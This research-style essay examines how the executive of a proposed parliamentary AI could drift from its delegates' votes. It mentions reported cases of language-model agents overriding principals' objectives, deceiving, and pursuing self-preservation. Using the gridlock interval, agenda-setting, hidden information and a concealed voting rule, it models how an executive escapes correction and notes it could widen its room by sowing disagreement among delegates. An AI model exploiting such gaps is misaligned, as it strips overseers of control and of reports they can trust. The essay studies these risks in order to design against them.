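# Keeping the executive of a parliamentary AI faithful to its delegates

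## What a parliamentary AI is and what remains to be done after a vote

A parliamentary AI is a proposed AI system in which votes among internal delegates decide what the system does. A delegate is a component that argues and votes for one value system, such as utilitarianism or the priorities of one of several owners. The delegates and their voting rules together form the parliament. A vote changes nothing by itself, so the system also needs an executive, the component that turns the parliament's decisions into actions. Nobody has built a full parliamentary AI. Philosophers have worked out the voting in some detail, and a few researchers have tried parts of it with language models. They have written far less about the executive, which has to decide what a vote means in practice and acts faster than the delegates can meet.

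### Voting under moral uncertainty

The idea comes from the problem of moral uncertainty in ethics. A person can know all the relevant facts and still not know what to do, because they are unsure which moral theory is right. Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a theory their credence in it. The standard way to handle uncertainty about facts is to multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest total. *Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009), a short blog post, gives two reasons why this method is hard to apply to uncertainty about moral theories. Many moral theories don't require people to always maximise value, and those that do measure different things. For example, creating a moderately happy person might raise the world's total happiness by 5 units and lower its average by 2. Someone torn between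 total and average utilitarianism has no obvious way to weigh the gain in one against the loss in the other.

Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament instead. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and vote, and the person acts on the result. Bargaining makes even a small delegation worth having. If someone puts 90 percent on egoism and 10 percent on total utilitarianism, the egoists win nearly everything, but the utilitarians can give way on minor matters in return for a concession on one they care about a great deal. In Bostrom's example, the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom presents the parliament as a metaphor that is not fully specified.

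Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turned the metaphor into a proposal. They favour a rule called proportional chances voting. The delegates first negotiate: they may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, add new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each then casts one vote per motion, and an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning. Under ordinary plurality voting, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. Under the lottery every vote shifts the odds, so even a large majority gains by finding an option that a small minority can live with. (The lottery is only something the delegates believe in; the option with the most votes actually wins.)

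In Newberry and Ord's worked example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40 percent credence in a utilitarianism that counts only humans, 30 percent in one that counts vertebrates, 10 percent in one that counts all animals, and 20 percent in a flat ban on eating pork. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would choose the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would have linguine with clams, at 50 percent. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none of them strongly opposes. They reach that verdict by judgement, since the case has too little structure for a formal result. The parliament's appeal is that nobody has to fix an exchange rate between theories, and a theory gains no power by treating every question as enormously important, because its number of seats depends only on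 credence.

### One system for several owners

The same design suits an AI that has to serve several parties, with seats representing shares in the enterprise instead of credences. Parties might want such a system because, as Critch (2017) explained in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, two nations that cannot agree on whose principles would govern a jointly owned AI will each build their own, and may end up in an arms race that leaves both less time for safety. Anything that makes agreement easier is therefore valuable even before the system exists.

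Critch's own solution uses a single policy instead of a parliament. Critch proved that when two parties hold different beliefs about the world, having the machine maximise a fixed-weight sum of their utility functions can leave both expecting less than they would from some other policy. To avoid this, the policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicted the machine's observations. If the parties start with equal weights, and one gave an 80 percent chance to what the machine then observes while the other gave it 20 percent, the weights move from 1:1 to 4:1. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) likens the process to settling a bet. This approach needs no delegates or meetings, but the parties must know each other's beliefs and commit to one policy for everything that follows. A parliament requires less of them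 at the start but leaves more to bargain over later.

Other writers favor a parliament because of moral risk. John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, argues that if everyone has a say over what advanced AI does, everyone's moral theories get seats, which hedges against one wrong theory controlling everything. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, start from arguments that evolution shaped human moral beliefs for reasons unconnected with their truth, and also recommend a parliamentary approach to aligning AI. These arguments give reasons to want a parliament but no evidence that one would work.

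A merger can also do without continuing votes. In the fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), three rival AIs jointly design a successor to enforce an arms control treaty and a secret, fixed division of outer space, with half going to one of them and a quarter to each of the others. Once the successor is running on most of the world's AI chips, its makers can only hope that they built the deal into its goals correctly. The successor is an executive without a parliament, so nobody can vote to correct it if it has misunderstood the deal.

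### A region to divide

We will use one example throughout. Several parties have merged their AIs into one, and the merged AI must decide what percentage of a newly opened region to leave undeveloped. Of its 100 delegates, 40 want 20 percent, 35 want 50 percent, and 25 want 80 percent. Each delegate prefers results closer to its own figure. 50 percent wins the vote.

The parliament could have reached a different result under a different voting rule. If every delegate votes for its favourite and the largest group wins, the answer is 20. If the parliament compares the options in pairs, 50 beats 20 by 60 votes to 40 and beats 80 by 75 to 25. Under proportional chances voting without any bargaining, the delegates face a lottery with a 40 percent chance of 20, a 35 percent chance of 50 and a 25 percent chance of 80. Whether they would all rather agree on 50 depends on how strongly they dislike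 results far from their own figure.

| Delegates | Figure they want | Distance from a certain 50 | Average distance under the lottery | Squared distance from a certain 50 | Average squared distance under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 30 | 25.5 | 900 | 1,215 |
| 35 | 50 | 0 | 19.5 | 0 | 585 |
| 25 | 80 | 30 | 34.5 | 900 | 1,755 |

If dislike grows in proportion to distance, the 40 delegates who want 20 do better with the lottery, so they have no reason to agree to 50. If it grows with the square of the distance, so that they find a result of 80 four times as bad as a result of 50, every group prefers a certain 50 to the lottery. The example assumes that bargaining has succeeded in this way. The executive will receive only the final figure, even though that figure depends heavily on the rule and the bargaining.

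### What the theory takes for granted

Newberry and Ord deliberately leave out most of the procedure surrounding a parliament's decisions. Like other work on moral uncertainty, theirs takes the decision as given, with its options and credences already specified. They advise convening the parliament where common sense suggests, when the moral stakes are more than trivial and the options are fairly well defined. They end by noting that a usable procedure would still have to settle when to convene, how to set motions, and when to repeal a policy.

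This is a fair simplification for a philosopher, because the parliament is imaginary and a real person picks the question, works out the result and acts on it. Bostrom simply instructs that person to act according to the parliament's decisions. A machine contains no such person, so some component has to do everything that the person did.

The theory itself suggests that these jobs carry power. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, suppose three theories each hold a third of the seats. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the parliament first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B and C and then puts the winner against A, A wins, so whoever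 orders the votes picks the outcome. The size of a motion also matters. If the parliament takes small questions one at a time, it can make a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than some other series, because no delegate had the chance to give way on an early question in exchange for a later one. Bundling everything into a single vote removes that problem but creates a question too large for anyone to answer.

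### A prototype that stops at the answer

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) describes a parliament made of language models. Its delegates represent deontology (an ethics of duties and prohibitions), utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and each consists of three models. A generator writes an answer to a moral question. A modifier rewrites the other delegates' answers to bring them closer to its own delegate's theory, and each answer is passed on until every other delegate has modified it. An evaluator then scores every finished answer between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the delegate's theory. What the paper calls "a very basic Judge" weights each score by the credence in that delegate's theory, adds up the weighted scores and picks the answer with the highest total.

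The judge is the closest thing in the design to an executive, but it only adds up scores, and the system's output is text. Ouwerx and colleagues hope that such a parliament could restrain a rogue AI faster than a human could, but their design has no component for doing so. The counting rule also departs somewhat from the theory. Newberry and Ord observe that adding up scores, with no bargaining or strategic voting, corresponds to maximising expected value across moral theories, and they propose the parliament as an alternative to that approach. In the prototype, compromise has to come from the rewriting.

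Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring, not the rewriting or the judge. They showed the mid-2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers and human-chosen scores under each theory, then had them score 20 new ones. In the baseline, the same models saw no examples and gave each answer a single score covering all three theories. Compared with the baseline, the sum of squared differences from the human scores fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT. The paper reports the average of the three reductions, 57.3 percent.

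Part of that gain results from the set-up. In one worked example, the answer is that a starving person may steal food, and humans scored it 0 for deontology, 0.8 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for virtue ethics. Even the best single score, 0.4, leaves an error of 0.32. A model restricted to one number therefore loses points on every question where the theories disagree, however good its judgement. That model was also given no examples to learn from. The result supports the modest conclusion that language models given examples can score answers from several moral standpoints with fair accuracy, but it has no bearing on whether a system would carry out what its delegates chose.

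Newer work with language models also produces text as its end result. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), simulated lawmakers rate candidate statements over several rounds until one statement becomes the shared position. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them while they are away. The users can inspect and correct the output.

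### The jobs around a vote

For a question about the region to end with half of it left undeveloped, something has to convene the parliament, frame the motion, count the votes, interpret the result, act on it and report back.

The component that decides when delegates meet can keep any awkward matter away from them. If a company applies to build a road across the protected half, for example, that component decides whether the old vote covers the road or the delegates must meet again. An old vote may also stop reflecting the delegates' views. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that an AI spread its moral uncertainty over many value systems and keep revising the weights as new arguments and experiences come in. In a parliament run this way, each value system's share of seats would change, and this year's delegates might no longer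 choose last year's 50. Framing also limits what can win. A motion that offers only 20 and 80 rules out 50 and gives the 35 delegates in the middle no reason to prefer either option. The counting rule can also change the result, as the same first preferences gave 20 under one rule and 50 under another.

After the count, the executive receives the parliament's decision. The decision in the form the executive receives it is called the mandate. Suppose the mandate reads "50 percent stays undeveloped". This leaves open whether the figure refers to the total area or only to land that could be built on, and whether a managed forest counts as undeveloped. The executive also has to choose which half to protect. A map that met the figure exactly by putting all the rock and marsh in the protected half would dismay most of the 60 delegates who wanted at least 50 percent. The executive's discretion is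 the set of actions it can take without breaking its mandate, and here it is large. Finally, the executive needs to tell the delegates what it did, in enough detail for them to compare it with what they voted for.

A designer can give these jobs to different components. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can count votes. Each job the executive does gives it more power over the result.

### Principals and agents

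Governments have long used this arrangement, which economists and political scientists analyse as a principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done and the agent does it. In *Abdication or Delegation?*, an article about the US Congress and the federal agencies, McCubbins calls it an agency loss when the agent's choices are worse for the principal than they could have been. The principal also bears agency costs, namely salaries and the effort of supervision. Congress delegates anyway because the agent is better at the task, which is also why people go to doctors.

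According to McCubbins, agency losses occur when three conditions hold together: the agent can act without prior consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective way to overturn its actions. An executive that acts faster than the delegates can meet satisfies the first condition by design. Conflicting interests are harder to judge in a machine, which has no career or budget to protect. But the 100 delegates disagree among themselves, so whatever the executive's training disposes it to favour will conflict with what some of them want.

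Economists distinguish between hidden information, which an agent has and its principal lacks, and hidden action, which the principal cannot observe. If only the executive has surveyed the region, the delegates cannot tell whether its map protects the best land or the worst. That is hidden information. Hidden action would be reporting that 50 percent of the region is protected while quietly licensing roads through the protected land. A complete log of the executive's actions would deal with hidden action but do little about hidden information. McCubbins argues that members of Congress have plenty of sources outside the agencies and that their main difficulty is judging which are accurate. Delegates inside a machine could be in a worse position if every measurement of the region reaches them through the executive.

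A parliament is most vulnerable to the lack of an effective check because it is made up of many principals. To overturn an agency's decision, Congress has to pass a law, and McCubbins points out that an agency can often protect its policy by pleasing one chamber or the president alone. Suppose the parliament decides to protect 50 percent of the region, but the executive protects 45. The gap between the decision and what the executive does is called drift, and here it is 5 points. Sixty delegates are worse off. The 40 who wanted 20 percent are better off than under the decision, and if reversing the executive takes 61 votes, they can keep the 45 percent in place.

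## Working out how far the executive can depart from a vote

If delegates vote to protect 50 percent of the region and the executive protects only 45, the 45 percent stands unless enough delegates will vote to reverse it. The number of votes needed to reverse or replace an executive action is the correction threshold. A designer who has chosen the threshold and knows roughly where the delegates stand can work out how far the executive could depart from a vote.

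The method is a simpler version, for a single parliament, of models of how the US Congress controls federal agencies. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, extended the principal-agent account from their 1987 article to include politicians who want different things. Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, combined presidential power, Congress, legal constraints and agency autonomy in one model.

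### The gridlock interval

A delegate's ideal point is the figure that delegate wants. If we number the 100 delegates in order of their ideal points, delegates 1 to 40 want 20 percent, 41 to 75 want 50 percent, and 76 to 100 want 80 percent. Let q be the correction threshold.

If the executive's figure is lower than the ideal point of delegate 101 − q, that delegate and everyone above it would gain from raising the figure, and those q delegates are enough to correct the executive. If the figure is higher than the ideal point of delegate q, the first q delegates would gain from lowering it, and they also have enough votes. Between those two ideal points is the gridlock interval, where fewer than q delegates would gain from a move in either direction, so the executive's figure stands.

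| Votes needed to correct | Delegates at the two ends | Interval if the groups want 20, 50 and 80 | Interval if the groups want 45, 50 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50th and 51st | 50 only | 50 only |
| 67 | 34th and 67th | 20 to 50 | 45 to 50 |
| 80 | 21st and 80th | 20 to 80 | 45 to 55 |

With a threshold of 67, an executive that prefers 30 can act at 30 and stay there. The 60 delegates who want at least 50 would like to return to 50, but they are seven votes short, and the other 40 prefer 30 to 50. With a threshold of 51, the same 60 delegates could force the return. With a threshold of 80, the delegates could not reverse a move to 30 or a move to 70.

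The interval grows in jumps as the threshold rises. With groups of 40, 35 and 25, any threshold up to 60 restricts the executive to the point 50. At a threshold of 61 it can choose anywhere from 20 to 50, and at 76 anywhere from 20 to 80. Raising the threshold by one vote can therefore widen the interval by 30 points, and a designer who doesn't know the group sizes in advance can't predict which thresholds will produce the jumps.

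There are reasons to set the voting threshold higher than 51. Parties that merge their AIs may each insist on a veto, and a high threshold stops a narrow majority from reopening every bargain. But a high threshold that protects the parliament's decisions also makes it harder to reverse the executive's departures from them. A designer could separate the two by requiring 67 votes to change the decision from 50 to something else, but only 51 to order the executive back to 50. That works only if somebody other than the executive can judge whether a given map departs from 50.

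### What widens the interval

The last column of the table shows that the executive has more room to depart from the vote when the groups disagree more. When they want 45, 50 and 55, even a threshold of 80 confines the executive to a range of 10 points, compared with 60 points when they want 20, 50 and 80. This is awkward for a parliamentary AI, because people want one precisely when their value systems are far apart. It also matters when deciding whether to give the executive any discretion at all.

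American government gives some support to the idea. McNollgast (the joint pen name of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast) observe in *The Political Economy of Law* that presidents can make policy by executive order when Congress is too divided to pass a law or stop the order. Such orders almost always survive court challenges, but most matter little, and Congress can use a spending bill to deny money for carrying them out. The theory has been hard to test directly because influence over an agency is difficult to measure. Clinton and colleagues (2014) tried to measure it by surveying nearly 2,000 federal executives in 128 agencies and bureaus. Given this difficulty, a designer can use the model to compare thresholds but not to make forecasts.

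Correcting the executive also requires the delegates to meet and stop whatever it has started. Suppose a delegate will therefore vote for a correction only if it brings the result more than 5 points closer to the delegate's ideal. With a threshold of 51, no correction can pass without the 35 delegates in the middle, because the other two groups pull in opposite directions, and those 35 will tolerate anything from 45 to 55. So even under simple majority rule, the executive can protect 45 percent after a vote for 50 without being corrected. With a threshold of 67, the interval grows from 20–50 to 15–55. The work of checking may also fall to a few delegates while all of them benefit, which gives each a reason to leave it to others. And a correction can't restore a forest that the executive has already cleared.

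Absences have the same effect as a higher threshold. If the rule requires 51 votes from all 100 delegates, and ten of the 60 who want at least 50 percent don't take part, the remaining 50 cannot bring the executive back from 30 percent.

Results can also change while the executive does nothing. Callander and Krehbiel give the example of a tax rule that lets managers of private equity and venture capital funds pay the lower capital gains rate on their fees. The rule has stayed the same, but who benefits, how much they gain and how much it costs the US Treasury have all changed. A river in the region might change course and flood a fifth of the protected half, leaving 40 percent of the region as protected dry land. If redrawing the map takes 67 votes, the 60 delegates who want to redraw it cannot do so, and the protected dry land stays at 40 percent even though nobody has disobeyed the mandate.

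Finally, the delegates who correct the executive may not be the ones who gave it its mandate. Asimow (1994) makes this point about Congress in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*. When an interest group complains that an agency has strayed, the current legislators respond, and their response reflects the current balance of power. If a parliament revises its seats as its credences change, the 20 percent group might grow from 40 delegates to 55. At a threshold of 51, the only stable point would then be 20. An executive that had faithfully kept to 50 would have to move, while one that had drifted to 20 before the seats changed could stay there.

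### More than one question at a time

All of this assumes that the delegates disagree about one number. McCubbins and colleagues show that the problem is worse with two. In their example, three legislators choose a pollution policy that can vary in how strict it is and in how far it favours existing factories over new ones. One legislator makes proposals, and the other two can only accept or reject them. The proposer picks the policy closest to its own ideal that one of the others will accept, and that policy becomes law. If the agency then does something else, its action becomes the new starting point, and the proposer may find it easier to win over the other colleague instead. The legislature then corrects the agency with a different deal from the first, which can leave two of the three legislators worse off than under the original law, even though all three can see exactly what the agency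 did.

The region example can show the same thing. Suppose the parliament must also decide what percentage of the income from the developed land goes to people living nearby. The 35 delegates in the middle want 80 percent paid out, and the other two groups want 20. Bargaining has produced a package that leaves 50 percent of the region undeveloped and pays out 50 percent of the income. The executive keeps half the region undeveloped, as ordered, but pays out only 30 percent of the income. Each delegate judges a result by its straight-line distance from the delegate's own ideal, with a percentage point of land counting as much as a percentage point of income.

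| Delegates | Ideal (undeveloped, paid out) | Distance from the package (50, 50) | Distance after the executive acts (50, 30) | Distance after the correction (35, 45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20, 20 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| 35 | 50, 80 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 38.1 |
| 25 | 80, 20 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 51.5 |

A correction takes only 51 votes, but the 35 cannot get the package back because the other 65 delegates prefer the executive's version. They can instead offer the 40 a new deal, with 35 percent undeveloped and 45 percent paid out, which passes with 75 votes. The 60 delegates who wanted at least half the region protected are then worse off than under the original package. The protected area has shrunk by 15 percent of the region, although the executive never changed it.

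With the groups placed like this, no package is safe at a threshold of 51, because any two groups have a majority and some pair can always agree on a change. A threshold of 76 requires all three groups to agree, so the executive is safe anywhere inside the triangle that joins their ideal points. McCubbins and colleagues draw the same triangle for the House, the Senate and the president, each of which can block a new law. An agency that stays inside the triangle faces no correction. If it leaves, all three will want to act, but they will probably not restore their original bargain.

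Their result depends on the agency and the politicians dealing with each other only once. A parliamentary AI would make decisions for years, so its delegates could threaten to punish an executive later for what it does now. But the threat would deter the executive only if enough delegates would want to carry it out, and in the example above, 65 of them are pleased with the executive's move.

McCubbins and colleagues conclude that politicians have to constrain an agency before it acts, partly through the procedures it must follow. In 1977, for example, Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep fuller written records of its rulemaking and explain the basis of its decisions more clearly. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* offers evidence against relying on such procedures, from a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for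 older people, pays doctors. The agency had to publish its plans and take comments, and it responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. Asimow suggests a reason: the comment procedure gives a law's opponents the same chance to speak as its supporters, and helps whoever is best organised at the time. A rule that makes the executive consult all the delegates before it acts could have the same weakness.

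### Setting the question

An executive can also use its power before the vote. The standard account of this is the agenda-setter model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. In the model, one party writes a proposal that the voters can only accept or reject, and a default takes effect if they reject it.

Suppose that 80 percent of the region is undeveloped now and will stay so unless the parliament votes for a change. The executive writes the motion and proposes 30 percent. The 40 delegates who want 20 percent vote for it, and so do the 35 who want 50, because 30 is 20 points from what they want and 80 is 30 points away. The motion passes with 75 votes, although 50 percent would have beaten both 30 and 80 in a head-to-head vote.

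An executive aiming for even less protection could have got it. The lowest whole-number offer that wins depends on the default as follows.

| Share undeveloped if the motion fails | Lowest offer that wins |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 |
| 80 | 21 |
| 60 | 41 |
| 50 | 50 |

The further the default is from what the middle delegates want, the worse an offer they will accept to escape it. In the first row, they accept an offer of 1 percent because it is 49 points from their ideal, while the default is 50 points from it. McNollgast make the same point about Congress, where control of the agenda is worth much more when the alternative is no policy at all, as with budgets and laws that expire, than when the existing policy continues. Making the executive's permissions expire regularly therefore limits the executive, but it also gives considerable leverage to whoever writes the motion for renewal.

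The simplest remedy is to let delegates propose amendments. A delegate would then propose 50, which beats 30 by 60 votes to 40. Legislatures sometimes give up the right to amend. Under US fast-track legislation, for example, Congress commits to voting on a treaty exactly as the president negotiated it. In a parliamentary AI, time pressure could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If the executive says it needs an answer within seconds, the delegates may have time only to vote yes or no.

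An executive that can both act and write motions has more power than the gridlock interval suggests. With a threshold of 51 the interval is the single point 50, but the executive could still cause drift by first pushing the undeveloped share up to 80 and then offering 30 as the only available correction. The motion would get 75 votes, and the record would show that the parliament had approved the result. McNollgast single out who can manipulate the default as a question that can matter for understanding how laws get made. A designer should therefore not let the component that acts on the region be the only one that can propose motions about it.

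### A voting rule hidden from the delegates

Newberry and Ord give someone running the procedure a different kind of advantage, because their delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide the vote, when the votes are actually counted in the ordinary way. Counting them stops an option that almost everyone dislikes from winning by luck. Newberry and Ord accept that members of a real parliament would see through the pretence, at least over time, but say that for an imaginary one "we are free to stipulate their ignorance". They add that the same move could deal with other voting problems, such as delegates misstating their preferences for tactical reasons.

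Keeping delegates ignorant of the real voting rule in a working system requires a component that counts the votes under one rule while the delegates believe in another. That component gains a power that the theory doesn't mention. Suppose 40 delegates vote for 20, 35 for 50 and 25 for 80, and the component announces that 80 has won. Under the real rule, 80 came last. But delegates who believe in the lottery gave it a 25 percent chance, so they will conclude that they were unlucky. The component can declare any option with at least one vote the winner without arousing suspicion. The deception protects minorities during the bargaining, but it leaves the delegates unable to check the count.

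Capable delegates probably wouldn't stay deceived for long. If votes kept splitting 40, 35 and 25, and the largest group won every time, five decisions would raise serious doubts, since a real lottery would produce that run only about once in a hundred times. If votes split 90 to 10, reaching the same level of doubt would take 44 decisions. If bargaining always ended in unanimous votes, the results would never reveal the rule. The deception would therefore fail soonest in a divided parliament, where small groups most need the protection. Delegates built from language models might not need this evidence, because Newberry and Ord's report is public and could be in their training data.

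A designer could hide the vote totals or erase the delegates' memories between sessions, but the delegates would then be unable to notice drift. If they discovered the real rule, the majority would no longer have a reason to bargain, and all the delegates would have good reason to doubt any other information they had been given. A real lottery with a draw that the delegates can verify seems safer, though an unpopular option would occasionally win. Requiring a minimum of, say, ten votes to enter the draw would reduce that risk, but it would take bargaining power away from the smallest groups.

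### Whether an executive without interests can drift

A natural objection is that these models are about officials with interests of their own, whereas a software component has none and so has no obvious reason to depart from its mandate.

The models do not have to assume that the executive is selfish. In the gridlock interval calculation, the only fact about the executive that matters is the figure it would choose if nobody stopped it. Asimow praises McNollgast for avoiding the common assumption that officials only want to expand their agencies or enrich themselves. McNollgast's officials pursue the public interest as they see it, but they see it differently from the legislators who wrote the law.

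A machine can have a consistent tendency without having a goal. Suppose the executive learned from land records that count timber plantations as undeveloped, while the delegates meant wild land. Every map it draws reaches 50 percent by including plantations, and about 30 percent is wild. The executive doesn't benefit from this or hide it, but with a threshold of 67 the result still stands.

Even an executive with no tendency to err in one direction can produce drift, because the threshold may let delegates correct some of its mistakes but not others. Suppose an executive aims at 50 and is equally likely to land on 40 or 60. If it lands on 40, 60 delegates want to correct it, which is too few to meet a threshold of 67. If it lands on 60, 75 delegates want to correct it, which is enough. If they always bring it back to 50, the average result is 45. With a threshold of 51, the parliament can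 correct both mistakes, and the bias disappears.

There is some evidence of similar tendencies in language models. In *Of Models and Tin-Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the principal wanted something that conflicted with the model's training. Both models overrode the principal's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour somewhat depending on who knew what, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its training. Both models are now old, and shopping is very different from governing a region, so the result is little evidence of how large the drift would be in a current system. But it shows that training alone can give an agent a stable position of its own.

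*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that agents built from language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people or other agents to pursue them. It applies the principal-agent framework both to people who delegate to models and to models that delegate to other models, as the delegates do to the executive. Agency loss, which it defines as the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did, is close to drift.

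Motive does affect how the executive uses its room to depart from a vote. An executive with a blind tendency towards 10 will act at 10, and all 100 delegates will vote to raise it. One that pursues 10 as a goal will work out the interval and stop at 20, where no correction can pass. It might also try to widen the interval, for instance by encouraging disagreement among the delegates or by making corrections harder to make.

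### The dispute over agency theory and AI

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the theory to argue against alarm. Hanson is replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and gather influence until people lose control. Hanson reads this as a claim about agents. Economists call what an agent earns beyond the cost of its services an agency rent, and Hanson finds nothing in their large literature to suggest that smarter agents extract ruinous rents. The models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with more capable advisers, and says that anyone who thinks AI is different has the burden of showing why.

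The literature supports this less well than it seems to. Most agency models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. These models can't produce disasters caused by actions nobody had thought of, so the absence of such disasters from the results isn't evidence that they are unlikely. Very few models have a principal who reasons less well than the agent, because most make both perfectly rational. The results also tend to depend heavily on small changes in the assumptions. Rents cover only what the agent gains from the job it was hired to do. They leave out the harm done by an agent that saves its earnings and later uses them against its principal, and Christiano's worry is largely about harm of that kind.

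Stuart Armstrong points out in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that Hanson's modest losses depend on institutions that can detect and punish an agent's abuses. He doubts that people can count on having such institutions for powerful AI. In a discussion of Hanson's young monarch under the post, one commenter thought the useful evidence would be whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, and agreed that being deposed doesn't fit well into the economists' account of agency losses.

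This removes a reason for confidence that AI agents will serve their principals well, though it doesn't prove that they will serve them badly. Economists could probably extend their models to estimate how much AI agents might earn, by varying the difficulty of monitoring or the number of competing agents. They would learn less about unforeseen actions, because the modeller must decide in advance what the agent can do and what the principal has overlooked. Meanwhile, legal scholars are applying the framework. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) combines the economic theory with the common law of agency to analyse the problems that AI agents pose.

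Most of this dispute doesn't apply to the drift model, which contains no wages or contracts and assumes nothing about how clever the executive is. Hanson's own list of what makes agents hard to manage is still useful, though. It includes having information that the principal and other agents cannot see, and being hard to replace. Both would be true of a single executive that runs everything and reports on itself.

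One of the objections to the agency literature also applies to the drift model. The gridlock interval is accurate only if the delegates see and understand what the executive has done. If they don't notice that the protected half is mostly plantation, the executive's map will stand at any threshold, including 51. An executive that the delegates cannot fully observe therefore has more room to depart from the vote than the interval indicates.

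## Choosing what kind of component carries out decisions

How far an executive can drift depends partly on what kind of component it is. It could be a fixed program that runs whatever the parliament has approved. It could be an arbiter that adds up the delegates' scores for every possible action and takes the one with the highest total. It could be an agent that works out for itself how to carry out a decision, such as a language model with access to tools. Or the system could have no separate executive and act only when a set number of delegates sign the action.

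| Design | After a vote to protect 50 percent of the region | Discretion left to the executive | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | The program enforces a boundary that the parliament approved | None outside the code | Circumstances change and the boundary doesn't |
| Arbiter | Delegates score each permit or boundary change, and the highest total wins | None, but the scales and the list of actions affect the result | Delegates' scores are misleading |
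| Agent with judgement | The agent draws the boundary and revises it as needed | Large | Drift |
| Co-signing | A set number of delegates sign each step | None | Nothing happens |

Nobody has compared all four kinds of component in one system. The evidence comes from robots, simulated games, software for online communities, and mathematical models of government. The most detailed plan for governing AI agents by fixed code has no results yet.

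### A fixed program

Delegates can read a program before it runs, which is its main attraction. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) bases a system of government on this readability. AI agents with different owners make the rules, software carries them out, and humans judge what went wrong. The agents' laws are smart contracts, which are programs that are stored on a blockchain and run exactly as written. Anyone can read the contract an agent voted for, even though they can't see how the agent reasons.

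A law starts as a proposal in ordinary language with at least five sponsors. The agents take a straw poll, debate for up to three rounds and then rank all the options. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons passes, provided 60 percent of the agents take part. Software checks the approved proposal against a constitution that only humans can change, for example to make sure the proposal stays within budget. An agent called the Codifier then turns the proposal into a coded contract by filling in a template. An automatic check compares every parameter in the contract with the approved proposal and rejects the contract if any differ.

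In the region example, this last check would catch a Codifier that wrote 45 where the delegates had approved 50, but it would miss a template that counted timber plantations as undeveloped land, because all the numbers would match. The Codifier may not alter a template's logic, but it still translates ordinary language into a formal specification, and that translation determines much of the meaning.

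The Codifier is one of the system's four "clerk" agents. The Speaker coordinates debates and the Regulator supplies the evidence for them, so clerks also do some of the jobs that give an agenda-setter its power. Clerks can't vote, and contracts limit what they may do. But Ruan and Zhang assume all four are trustworthy. They leave to future work what a compromised clerk could do, whether agents should elect their clerks, and whether several parties should have to agree on the code. A designer who wants a faithful executive can't put these questions off, because a dishonest Codifier could defeat the vote before any software ran.

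The software also does less than the slogan suggests. A contract fixes each task's budget, deadline and quality standard, and agents then bid to do the work. For the region, the contract could specify 50 percent, but an agent would still draw the map. Ruan and Zhang add several checks on that agent, including a monitor that freezes it if it departs from its usual behaviour. They acknowledge that these checks can't guarantee that an agent does its task correctly.

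The experiment was still in progress when the paper came out, and the paper reports results only from a feasibility pilot with five agents and mock contracts. The plan is to run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four sets of rules, ten times each. The study is meant to test 25 hypotheses registered in advance, some of them in a second experiment on scale. One hypothesis, that agents comply more when contracts enforce the rules than when prompts only state them, bears directly on the choice of executive. The study also simulates human judgement with a fixed decision rule, which will be more consistent than real people.

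Both authors work at the NetX Foundation. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) builds the same separation of powers on NetX's blockchain, which has its own token. The foundation therefore stands to gain if people conclude that governing AI agents requires a blockchain. A parliament inside a single machine could get much of the benefit from readable code, a parameter check and a log that the executive can't edit.

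### Second thoughts about fixed rules

Schneider, in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, describes a reluctant change of mind about fixed programs after working on democratic software for online communities. A mechanism is deterministic if the same inputs always give the same output, as when 51 percent of the votes wins an election, whereas a judge's ruling is non-deterministic. Governments use both kinds, and Schneider classes US elections and impeachment as deterministic, and legislative debate and presidential authority as non-deterministic.

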